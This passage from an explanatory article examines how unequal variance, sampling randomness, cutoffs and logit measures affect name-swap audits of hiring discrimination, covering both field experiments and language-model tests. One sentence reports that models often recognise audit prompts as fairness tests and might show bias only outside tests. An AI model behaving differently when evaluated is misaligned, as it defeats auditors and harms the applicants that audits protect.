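| Turkish men, immediate interviews | Belgium | −5.6 | +7.3 (8.7) | 0.55 |
| Middle Eastern men | Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay men | Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Lesbians | Cyprus | −41.1 | −49.9 (1.6) | 2.27 |
| Malays, compared with Chinese | Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
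| Chinese | Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Indian | Canada | −5.6 | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| Chinese with an English first name | Canada | −6.3 | −2.9 (5.4) | 0.84 |
| Pakistani | Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Greek | Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| British | Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| Black names | United States | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

After the correction, six of the 13 estimates still show discrimination, counting the American one, which is significant only at the 10% level. The other seven shrank to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Neumark and Rich conclude that the experimental evidence of discrimination in hiring is probably less robust than it looks.

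That count makes the evidence of discrimination look weaker than it is. The estimate for Pakistani applicants in Canada hardly changed, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The estimate for Greek applicants became nearly five times as large and lost significance only because its standard error grew so much. Neither result suggests that unequal spread caused the original gap. Neumark and Rich acknowledge that they sometimes fail to find discrimination because they use the more flexible model even where the data do not reject the simpler one. They accept the loss of precision to remove a possible bias.

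The estimates are not independent, because the two Belgian rows come from the same applications and the six Canadian rows share a comparison group. When the results are counted by experiment, the finding of discrimination held up after the correction in Sweden, Cyprus and the United States, disappeared in Belgium, reversed in Malaysia and gave mixed results in Canada. The correction enlarged all six estimates for which the ratio of spreads was 1.26 or more, and shrank or reversed all five for which it was 0.84 or less.

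Belgium is the strongest case for the critique. For callbacks, the data clearly rejected equal spreads of hidden traits, and the variance effect of 14.1 points was more than enough to explain the whole gap. The Malaysian result is harder to accept. A ratio of 0.11 means that hidden traits varied nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malays, and Malays would then have been favoured by 24 points. Employers might instead have given far more weight to the grades and skills of Malay applicants. The overidentification test showed no sign of a problem (p = 0.94), but it would miss this if the extra weight was similar for every qualification.

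The housing results were much more stable. All seven estimates stayed statistically significant, and five of them moved by about one point or less. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord cares mainly about whether the tenant can pay, which a short application can show, whereas an employer cares about many things that a résumé leaves out. Another possible reason follows from the formula for the variance effect. In the five stable cases, between 39% and 59% of majority applicants got a yes, so the typical application was fairly close to the cutoff, where unequal spread has little effect. The two estimates that moved more were for offers of an immediate viewing in Sweden, which only about a quarter of majority applicants received. One gap grew from 9.1 to 14.6 points and the other fell from 11.0 to 7.4.

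Other researchers have applied the correction to their own experiments. Neumark and Rich report that a reanalysis of four Swedish studies did not change the estimates much. In an American study of recent graduates, the correction suggested that the original analysis had understated discrimination against Black applicants, but neither the level effect nor the variance effect was statistically significant.

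### An experiment designed for the correction

All ten studies had varied applicants' qualifications for reasons other than the correction. Neumark, Burn and Button (2016), in *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, planned the variation for the correction from the start. The correction is well suited to studies of age because differences in training and experience accumulate over a career, so hidden traits might well vary more among older workers.

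The researchers sent about 7,000 applications from fictitious men aged either 29 to 31 or 64 to 66, for jobs in retail sales, security and cleaning. Each employer received résumés of only one skill level, low or high. Each high-skill résumé had five features drawn at random from a list of seven, which included a college qualification, fluent Spanish, volunteer work, an employee-of-the-month award and no typing errors.

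| Job | Callbacks, younger men | Callbacks, older men | Ordinary estimate, in points | Level effect, in points | Ratio of spreads, older to younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 20.9% | 14.7% | −4.4 | −0.5 (3.9) | 0.84 |
| Security | 24.3% | 21.7% | −2.8 | −5.8 (3.0) | 1.16 |
| Cleaning | 32.1% | 29.6% | −3.2 | −8.4 (9.4) | 1.33 |

The ordinary estimates adjust for skills, city and other details, so they differ slightly from the raw gaps. Before the correction, only retail showed clear discrimination. The correction reduced the retail estimate to almost zero and more than doubled the estimates for security and cleaning. Neumark and colleagues take this as a reason to design future experiments that allow the correction.

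The retail result does not rule out age discrimination, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points against older men to 7 points in their favour and includes the original estimate. The skills were also a poor basis for the correction, because they barely affected retail employers' decisions. The most useful one, the employee-of-the-month award, raised callbacks by 3.3 points with a standard error of 2.8. The researchers had chosen the skills after reading many real résumés, but employers did not always respond as expected. In security jobs, the same award lowered callbacks by 7 points. In cleaning jobs, a college qualification and technical skills each raised callbacks by about 13 points. Effects that large would have suited the method well, but that part of the experiment had only 845 applications.

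The full experiment was much larger, with more than 40,000 applications, and included women. In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) found robust evidence of discrimination against older women, especially those close to retirement age. The evidence for men was considerably weaker after the researchers corrected for unequal spread and other possible biases.

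## Where the randomness comes from when a language model decides

Neumark's correction accounts for traits that a résumé leaves out and an employer may guess at. In a name-swap test of a language model, the résumé describes no real person, and the auditor controls every word the model receives. Yet models give different answers to similar applications, and sometimes to the same one. Heckman and Siegelman's argument applies to these tests only if something makes the scores vary more for one group's names than for the other's.

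The randomness in a language model's decision could come from five sources: the random choice of the answer word, variation between runs on the provider's servers, differences among résumés and job ads, traits the model infers from the name, and the reasoning it writes before answering.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a loop. A neural network takes the prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The loop repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

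In a test with one-word answers, only the first pass matters. The network computes a score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. If we ignore every token except "yes" and "no", the yes score minus the no score is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a yes. Write L for the logit and T for the temperature:

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−L/T))

Suppose L is 1.0 when the application carries the name Emily Walsh and 0.8 when it carries the name Lakisha Washington. At a temperature of 1, the model answers yes 73.1% of the time for Emily and 69.0% of the time for Lakisha. At a temperature of zero, it always answers yes for both.

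The logit serves as the latent score, and the cutoff is zero. A one-word answer therefore satisfies Heckman and Siegelman's premise that a yes depends on whether a score exceeds a cutoff. A rating satisfies it only if someone later chooses a rating that counts as a pass.

### Sampling the answer word

Sampling mathematically cannot be a source of unequal variance, though it is a natural candidate for the unobservables because it adds chance to a decision that would otherwise depend only on the prompt.

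Chatzi and colleagues use a standard result called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, draw a random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and add it to the token's score. Then pick the token with the highest total. This procedure picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. With only two tokens, the difference between the two random numbers is all that matters, so the rule becomes

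yes if L + Tε > 0

where ε (epsilon) follows the logistic curve, a symmetrical curve with a standard deviation of about 1.81.

This has the same form as the employer's hiring rule, with L in place of the application's distance from the cutoff and Tε in place of the hidden traits. However, the distribution of ε is the same for every prompt, so a name can change L but not the standard deviation of the noise, which is 1.81T. Two applications with equal logits therefore have equal chances of a yes, however weak or strong the applications are. This follows from the sampling rule, so it holds for any model that samples a one-word answer this way.

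Sampling can work in other ways, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out, and methods that produce identical probabilities can disagree about what the model would have answered to a different prompt. The derivation still holds because it depends only on the probabilities. It also holds when the sampler first discards unlikely tokens, as is common. If the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens that together exceed 95% probability, a yes with a 4% chance never appears, while one with a 6% chance still can. This cutoff makes the probability of a yes change more abruptly with the logit, but in the same way for both names.

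An auditor can also remove much of the sampling noise from a comparison by using the same random draw, ε, for both applications. With separate draws, the answers for Emily and Lakisha will differ 41% of the time, mostly by chance. With the same draw, they differ only when ε lifts Emily's logit above zero but not Lakisha's, which happens 4.1% of the time, exactly the difference between their yes rates. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applied the same idea to comparisons between models and reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

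### Variation between runs

At a temperature of zero the sampler adds no noise, but a model can still answer the same prompt differently. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. Each batch may give repeatable results, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

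In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts alongside different sets of other prompts and measured how the token probabilities changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The pattern was similar across four models and several kinds of chip. In a yes/no test at temperature zero, such small variations change the answer only when yes and no have nearly equal scores.

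In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' answers changed between repeated runs of simulated medical decisions. They ran four models on their own computer, five times each at temperature zero. Three gave the same answers every time, and the fourth gave different answers in 2.7% of comparisons between runs. When they tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, through a commercial service, its answers differed in 22 of 960 comparisons, or 2.3%.

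Gao and colleagues treated their temperature-zero decisions as deterministic, although they too used commercial services. Some of their discordant pairs may therefore come from randomness on the server rather than from the change of name. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs, far more often than the smaller GPT-oss model gave different answers to the same prompt in the medical test. This suggests that names caused many of the differences, but the tasks and models are not the same, and only rerunning the hiring prompts could settle the question.

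Server variation has no obvious way to differ by group, because the other requests in a batch do not depend on the applicant's name. An auditor could create a difference by sending all the White names at a quiet time and all the Black names at a busy one, but mixing the order of the requests prevents this.

### Résumés, job ads and names

If a model at temperature zero gives each prompt a fixed answer, a yes rate of 30% means that 30% of the prompts score above the cutoff. Neumark had to explain why employers who see the same paper application would decide differently, but the model's answers vary only because the applications and postings do.

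The auditor can observe every difference among the résumés because it has their full text. These differences are also balanced across groups, since each résumé appears once under each name. They still matter for Heckman and Siegelman's premise about standardisation. The auditor chooses how strong the applications are and how demanding the jobs are, which determines how many decisions lie close enough to the cutoff for a name to change them.

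The model may also infer traits from the name, such as social class, age or immigrant background, much as an employer might. For a given name and résumé, this inference is part of the calculation that produces the logit. If the model associates Lakisha with a poorer neighbourhood and lowers the logit as a result, the lower logit is an effect of the name, since there is no actual neighbourhood that varies.

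A model could even have learned to associate one group with greater variation among applicants. It could then favour that group's weak résumés and mark down its strong ones, like the employer in Heckman and Siegelman's argument. However, the variation would exist only in the model's associations, and the name would still cause the difference in decisions.

Inferred traits can add variation when an auditor uses several names for each group. One group's names might have more diverse associations than the other's, which would spread its scores more widely even for identical résumés. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, show how much one name can matter. They gave models the same medical cases under different names and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 10. Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher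 than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above Baker's and only 0.01 above Todd Walsh's.

The two names' averages differ by only about a tenth of a point, and Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference. Still, an auditor who used Greg Baker as the only White male name would have attributed the pattern to race and sex. Unlike an applicant's hidden traits, this variation is visible to an auditor who compares results name by name.

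### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. When they do, the sampler makes hundreds or thousands of random choices, and each one changes the text on which the final answer depends. The reasoning may emphasize an applicant's long experience in one run and a missing qualification in another, so the logit for the final yes or no is itself random.

The derivation for a single token no longer protects the comparison. Each token still gets the same sampling noise under every name, but the name can change which arguments are likely and how much they affect the answer. Suppose that, under one name, the reasoning either raises or lowers the logit by 2, with equal chances, while under another name it does so by only 0.5. The average logit is the same for both names. Applying the formula for the probability of a yes to each possible logit, and averaging,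 gives these rates at a temperature of 1:

| Average logit | Yes rate with widely varying arguments | Yes rate with similar arguments |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| +1 | 61.1% | 72.0% |

As in Heckman and Siegelman's argument, more variation helps the weaker application and hurts the stronger one, but here the variation comes from the model's own arguments. The example derives only what could happen if the effects of those arguments varied more under one name than the other. A difference in their average effect would not be enough.

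In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that names do change the arguments a model makes. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and selected eight prompts for which its answers varied from run to run. For each résumé and name, they had the model write out its reasoning 500 times, then restarted it from each sentence to see how that sentence affected the chance of a yes. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified strongly favoured a no, and remarks about irrelevant strengths, such as speaking Spanish, often counted against the candidate as well.

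The researchers compared the reasoning for Black women and White men, the two groups with the largest difference in decisions. Sentences that favoured a yes tended to appear more often for the group with the higher yes rate, although the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, and the results were statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. These findings support the idea that names affect decisions through the written reasoning, but they do not show whether the arguments were more varied for one group. The researchers had also deliberately chosen prompts with unstable answers.

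The intermediate text may also come from another model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise résumés under eight combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences of each summary described the applicant's experience, and the fourth explained how well it fitted the job. A second model then rated the applicant from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini rated applicants from the original résumés, it consistently scored some groups higher than others. When it rated them from only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summaries, the differences between groups disappeared, but the scores for each application became more scattered.

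The gap between an application's highest and lowest score across the eight names averaged 0.74 points with the sentence alone and 0.53 with the résumé. With 6 as the passing score, two names on the same application received different decisions 8.8% of the time with the sentence alone and 5.6% with the résumé. Written text can therefore make decisions more erratic without consistently favouring any group. A false gap of Heckman and Siegelman's kind would also require scores to vary more under one group's names than under another's.

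### What a paired prompt identifies

For each pair of prompts, the model has some probability of a yes under the White name and some probability under the Black name. At a temperature of zero, these may both be either 0% or 100%. The callback gap estimates the average difference between the two probabilities across all the pairs:

average effect of the swap = average of (yes probability with White name − yes probability with Black name)

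The difference in yes rates between the two names is a causal effect, because the auditor changes only the name. Estimating it does not require a normal distribution, equal variance for the two names, or the assumption that qualifications carry the same weight under both. Randomness in the answers makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that the runs are independent and the auditor treats requests with either name the same way. If a name changes the yes rate only by making the model's reasoning more varied, that change is still an effect of the name.

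Heckman and Siegelman's premise about unobservables fails in its original form because no trait of a real applicant varies within a pair, so no such trait can account for the gap. The equivalent claim about employers is harder to defend, because an employer's response to a name may depend on what the employer knows or guesses about the people who have it.

The estimate applies only to the names, prompts and settings in the test. A model may respond differently if the wording changes or if the prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked three models to classify their hiring prompts. When the prompts showed one applicant at a time, Sonnet 5 labelled 10% of them as fairness tests and Gemini labelled 96%. A model that recognises the test might show no gap there but show one when it screens real applications.

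The callback gap alone is still not enough to tell a level effect from a variance effect. Many readers will take the gap to mean that the model penalizes one group, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

### A name that weakens the response to qualifications

The critique weakens that stronger claim most when a name changes how much the model responds to qualifications. Suppose x measures the strength of a résumé and follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's score is x under one name and 0.8x under the other, so each score under the second name is a fifth closer to zero. The model scores résumés without sampling, server variation or written reasoning.

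The average score is zero under both names, so a test that compares average ratings would find no difference. The yes rates nevertheless differ:

| Cutoff | Yes rate when the score is x | Yes rate when the score is 0.8x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21.2% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −0.8 | 78.8% | 84.1% |

At a cutoff of 0.8, a résumé passes under the first name if x is above 0.8, but under the second only if x is above 1. The 5.3% of résumés between those values pass only under the first name, and none pass only under the second, so every discordant pair favours the first name. An auditor with a large sample would report overwhelming evidence of bias against the second name at this cutoff, and equally strong evidence of bias in its favour at a cutoff of −0.8.

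Both reports would be correct that the name causes applicants with identical résumés to get different answers. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the model generally favours or penalises one of the names. A weaker response to qualifications helps or hurts a group depending on where the cutoff lies, whereas a constant penalty could never help it.

The choice of résumés can also change the gap, even when the model stays the same. With a single cutoff of 0.8, stronger or weaker résumés can change the size of the gap but not its direction. Job ads vary in how demanding they are, though, so suppose half have a cutoff of 0.8 and half have a cutoff of −0.8. With the original résumés, the two gaps cancel. If the average résumé strength is 1 instead of 0, more résumés fall in the range that the demanding jobs affect, and the overall gap is 3.3 points against the second name. If the average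 is −1, the gap is 3.3 points in the second name's favour.

Heckman and Siegelman's formula gives these same yes rates for standard deviations of 1 and 0.8, but here the spread comes from how the model responds to qualifications that the auditor wrote and can vary. The auditor can therefore check for the problem directly, by testing stronger and weaker résumés or by recording scores. The example doesn't show whether names actually change the spread of models' scores, which has to be measured.

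Technical settings can also shift decisions relative to the cutoff. Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and a more precise copy through an online service. On the same medical cases, the online copy recommended the high dose of an opioid painkiller about 25 percentage points more often. The differences between patient groups did not change significantly. But if a model responded less strongly to the facts under some names, a shift this large could change the size or even the direction of the gap between groups.

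### How often models contradict themselves

The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when someone runs the same prompt again. Auditors need it to interpret discordant pairs, because a model that answers differently for Emily and Lakisha might also have given two different answers if both prompts had said Emily.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this randomness with 16 invented medical cases. A model worked through each case in stages, making six yes/no decisions such as whether to admit the patient. They ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each case without changing the patient description, and compared every pair of runs. The answers differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate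 ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates.

Claude Haiku gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. Taking the majority answer of five runs lowered the floor by 39% (confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting helps little when the model is evenly divided. It also changes what the auditor is testing, since a company that runs the model once per applicant does not take a majority vote.

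It may seem that an auditor could subtract the floor from the rate of discordant pairs and attribute the rest to the name. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. If the probability of a yes is p, two independent runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For two names with yes probabilities p and q, the expected rate of disagreement is

average of the two floors + (p − q)²

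In the earlier example, the model says yes to Emily with probability 73.1% and to Lakisha with probability 69.0%. The floor, the rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree, is 39.3% for Emily and 42.8% for Lakisha, or 41.1% on average. Swapping the names raises the rate of disagreement above that average by less than 0.2 percentage points, despite the real difference of 4.1 points. A swap can therefore change answers about as often as a rerun does, even when the name has a real effect. The direction of the changes is more informative, and McNemar's test uses it while needing only one run of each prompt.

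The comparison also has to treat random seeds consistently. A seed is a number that fixes the sampler's random draws, if the service lets users set it. Young and Matthews tested whether four models would recommend a strong opioid, comparing reruns of the same prompt with swaps between a White man's name and another patient's name.

| Model | Same prompt, different seeds | Different names, same seed | Different names, different seeds |
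|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16.0% | 8.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

The third column gives the fair comparison and is fairly close to the floor. Comparing the first two columns makes the names appear to matter less than chance because the swaps in the second column share a seed, which removes part of the noise, while the reruns use different seeds. In a larger set of tests with 17 models, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than a rerun did by a median of 0.5 percentage points. Using the same seed did not help any of the models that wrote out their reasoning, probably because once a name changes one word of the reasoning, the same random draws apply to different text.

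Reruns can also identify which applications are fragile. In Nghiem and colleagues' résumé summaries, 72% to 88% of the applications whose evaluative sentence changed greatly after a name swap also changed greatly when rerun with the same name. Name swaps mostly altered the wording for applications whose summaries already varied between reruns.

A high noise floor is not evidence of the unequal variance that Heckman and Siegelman describe. If a model's decision changes in a quarter of reruns under every name, its decisions are unreliable, but the noise gives neither group an advantage at a given logit. Different floors for two groups would not prove that the underlying noise differs, either. Sampling adds identical noise for Emily and Lakisha, but their floors are 39.3% and 42.8% because Lakisha's yes probability is closer to 50%. A floor of zero does not rule out unequal variance. The model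 that scores résumés as x under one name and 0.8x under the other makes the same decision on every rerun, yet the direction of its gap depends on the cutoff.

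## How yes/no cutoffs shrink, enlarge or reverse a gap

A small change in score alters a yes/no answer only if the application was already close to the cutoff, so the size of the callback gap depends on how many applications are near it. A name that changes a model's score by the same amount on every application can therefore produce a large gap in one test and almost none in another, even when the scores are equally spread for both groups.

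### The same shift at different yes rates

Suppose a model's logit is 0.2 higher under a White name than under a Black name, whatever the application, and the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1. The name has a pure level effect, but the gap depends on how often the model says yes:

| Black yes rate | White yes rate | Gap in points | Black yes rate divided by White | Black rejection rate divided by White |
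|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 11.9% | 1.9 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 95.0% | 95.9% | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.21 |

For a small shift, a simple rule gives the approximate gap:

callback gap ≈ shift × density of scores at the cutoff

The density is the share of decisions per unit of score. When the model samples its answer, the score includes the sampling noise, and the density at the cutoff is p(1 − p) for a yes rate of p. The density is therefore 0.25 at a yes rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0475 at 95%. Multiplying these densities by 0.2 gives gaps of 5.0, 1.8 and 0.95 points, close to those in the table.

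When a model rejects or accepts almost everyone, the acceptance rates of two groups can't differ much. Researchers call these floor and ceiling effects. An auditor who tests only excellent résumés may find a gap of less than a percentage point and conclude that the model is fair, although the same preference would produce a five-point gap on borderline résumés.

The callback gaps in the two benchmark field experiments differ much more in logits than in percentage points. If we treat each gap as a constant shift, the shift is 0.44 logits for the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and 0.12 for the large firms in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

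### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

American regulators often compare two groups' selection rates by dividing one by the other. Gaebler and colleagues explain that a ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. A New York City law in force since 2023 requires audits of automated hiring tools to report a similar ratio.

For a constant shift of s logits, the ratio depends on the yes rate p of the group with the lower score:

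ratio = e^(−s) + p(1 − e^(−s))

With a shift of 0.2, the ratio is 0.82 + 0.18p. This is never below 0.82, so the model passes the four-fifths rule at every yes rate. With a shift of 0.3, the ratio is 0.74 + 0.26p, which is below 0.8 when p is less than about 23%. That model would fail the rule if it accepted 10% of Black applicants (a ratio of 0.77), but pass if it accepted 50% (0.87) or 95% (0.99).

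The ratio of rejection rates is most sensitive when a model accepts nearly everyone, unlike the ratio of yes rates, which is most sensitive when the model accepts few people. At the highest yes rate in the table, Black applicants are 21% more likely to be rejected than White applicants, although the ratio of yes rates is almost 1.

### When the model always gives its likelier answer

At a temperature of zero, a shift of 0.2 changes the answer only for applications whose logit is between −0.2 and 0 under the Black name. The table compares the shift's effect on five applications at a temperature of zero with its effect when sampling at a temperature of 1.

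| Logit, Black name | Logit, White name | Answers at temperature zero | Chance of a yes when sampling, Black name | Chance of a yes when sampling, White name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | −2.0 | No for both | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| −1.0 | −0.8 | No for both | 26.9% | 31.0% |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | Yes for the White name only | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | Yes for both | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| 2.9 | 3.1 | Yes for both | 94.8% | 95.7% |

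At temperature zero, the gap is 20 points, and leaving out the third application would reduce it to zero. With sampling, the expected gap is 3.1 points, and leaving out the third application would reduce it only to 2.7.

Larger tests are less fragile. If the logits are spread evenly over a wide range, testing at temperature zero and sampling give the same gap on average. The results differ when the model is decisive. For example, if no application has a logit between −1 and 1, a test at temperature zero will show no gap, however many applications it includes, while sampling can still show a gap of up to about four percentage points. An auditor who wants to know what a particular employer's applicants experience should use that employer's settings. An auditor who wants to know whether the model has a preference would do better to record the probability of a yes, either by running each prompt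 many times or by reading it directly.

### Measuring the shift in logits

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) measured the model's probability of a yes directly. They tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 70 decisions such as whether to make a job offer, approve a loan or issue a visa. A yes was always the favourable answer. In one version, the prompts stated the person's age, race and gender, and the researchers tried every combination of nine ages, five races and three genders for each decision, 9,450 prompts in all. In another, a name signalled race and gender.

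For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability that the model's next token would be "yes", divided it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and converted the result to a logit. They then used a regression to estimate how much each trait changed the logit, with a 60-year-old White man as the baseline.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in probabilities would be easier to interpret, but they chose logits because of floor and ceiling effects. If the model already says yes to White men 95% of the time, favouring another group can add at most five percentage points. Dropping the questions with extreme yes rates would have given each model a different test, because those questions differ from model to model.

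The model favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group over White men, and disfavoured people over 60. The race and gender effects were much smaller when only a name signalled race or gender, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant. Emotional wording made the preferences larger and a formal bulleted list made them smaller, but neither changed their direction. A new wording can also make a model answer yes more often overall. That alone could change a gap measured in probabilities, whereas a gap measured in logits would stay the same if every logit shifted by the same amount.

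Tamkin and colleagues note that a shift of 1.0 on their scale raises a yes rate from 50% to 73%. The same shift raises a yes rate from 10% to 23%, or from 95% to 98%.

Averaging logits uses no cutoff, so it also avoids the false gap that Heckman and Siegelman described. But it assumes that equal distances in logits represent equal amounts of preference. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% is 2.3 logits, slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%, yet it changes fewer than one decision in a thousand. A few questions on which the model is almost certain could therefore dominate an average.

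The average is also a poor summary if the shift differs greatly between decisions. Tamkin and colleagues partly addressed this by letting each trait's effect vary by question. The effect of stating that someone was Black was positive for almost every question. But if a name weakens the model's response to qualifications, as in the earlier example where scores were a fifth closer to zero, the average difference in logits can be zero even though the yes rates differ at almost every cutoff.

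### Trying every cutoff

Ratings allow a researcher to choose the cutoff after collecting the data, or to try them all. Kessler, Low and Sullivan did this in *Incentivized Resume Rating* (2019) with 72 employers who hired students from the University of Pennsylvania. Each employer rated 40 résumés from 1 to 10. The employers knew the résumés were invented, but they had a reason to rate honestly because they would receive the résumés of ten real students chosen to match their ratings.

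The researchers then supposed that employers would call back everyone rated at or above a cutoff, and calculated the callback gap at each possible cutoff. An internship at a prestigious firm raised ratings by about 0.9 points on average. It increased callbacks at every cutoff, but much more in the middle of the scale than at either end. Kessler and colleagues point out that this is partly mechanical, since the gap cannot exceed five percentage points if only 5% of the favoured group get a callback. A degree from Wharton, the university's business school, helped in the middle of the scale but made no difference at ratings of 9 or 10, so a field experiment with very selective employers would probably have missed that preference.

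Across all employers, race and gender had no significant effect on average ratings. But the 21 employers who wanted science, engineering or mathematics students rated White women and non-White men about half a point lower than White men. For these employers, the callback gap between White men and everyone else reached 10 percentage points at one cutoff and was smaller at the others.

The gap did not reverse at any cutoff, because at every rating the share of White men who scored at least that high was no smaller than the share of other candidates who did. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It always holds when the two groups' score distributions differ only by a constant shift. If the scores follow bell curves with different spreads, the gap always reverses at some cutoff, because the group with the wider spread has a larger share of its members at both extremes, but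 that cutoff may be one that nobody would use.

### Moving the cutoff on ChatGPT's scores

Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, asked a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to score how likely it would be to invite job candidates to an interview, then applied every cutoff from 1 to 100 to the scores. The study paired 1,920 job ads from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, with 18 candidates each. The 18 CVs for each ad were identical except for the names, which signalled nine ethnic backgrounds and two genders.

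Candidates with Dutch names scored 67.6 on average and the others 65.9. Dutch names had an advantage at every cutoff from 50 to just below 80. Almost everyone passed at lower cutoffs, and almost everyone failed at higher ones.

| Cutoff | Dutch names invited | Other names invited | Gap in points | Ratio | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74.9% | 69.2% | 5.7 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 75 | 18.8% | 16.0% | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

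Lippens concludes from the ratios that discrimination is greater at a cutoff of 75, but the gap in points and the difference in logits are both larger at 60. Candidates without Dutch names were 23% more likely to be rejected at a cutoff of 60, but only 3% more likely at 75. The scores are the same in both rows, so which cutoff is more discriminatory depends on the measure.

The density rule works only roughly here because the model used a few round numbers far more than the rest. It scored exactly 70 in 42% of cases and exactly 50 in another 25%. Raising the cutoff from 70 to 71 would therefore reject an additional two fifths of all candidates. If the scores had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the difference of 1.7 points would have produced gaps of about 4.6 percentage points at a cutoff of 60 and 4.1 at 75, instead of 5.7 and 2.8.

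The scores also varied slightly more for the other names (standard deviation 13.3) than for Dutch names (12.6). If the scores followed bell curves with these values, the gap would reverse at a cutoff of about 98, far above the range in which the model's scores separated candidates. The difference in spread was therefore too small to matter at any cutoff an employer would be likely to choose.

Base rates also affect comparisons with human employers. At a cutoff of 75, the ratio for Arab names was 0.85, compared with an average of 0.59 in field experiments worldwide. Lippens notes that those experiments used different names and comparison groups, but the success rates at this cutoff are similar, since human recruiters respond positively to about 20% of applications. At a cutoff of 60, the model invites about 70% of candidates. That higher rate alone brings the ratio closer to 1, so the model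 would look less biased than recruiters even if its preference were the same as theirs.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They gave each résumé one randomly chosen name instead of submitting it under several. They then applied cutoffs from 60 to 85 in steps of five, because the model's scores were usually multiples of five. About 35% of résumés passed at a cutoff of 80.

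| Group, compared with White men | Difference in average score | Difference in pass rate at a cutoff of 80, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 |

The average differences were less than half a point on a 100-point scale, but at this cutoff they changed the outcome for more than one applicant in a hundred. White women had a smaller average difference than Black men, yet the two groups' pass rates differed from White men's by the same amount. This could be chance, or the names may have had different effects near 80 than elsewhere on the scale. Either way, an average difference in scores does not determine the gap at a particular cutoff. The researchers later extended the experiment to five models, and report in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that these too favoured women and disadvantaged Black men.

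### A reversal among real applicants

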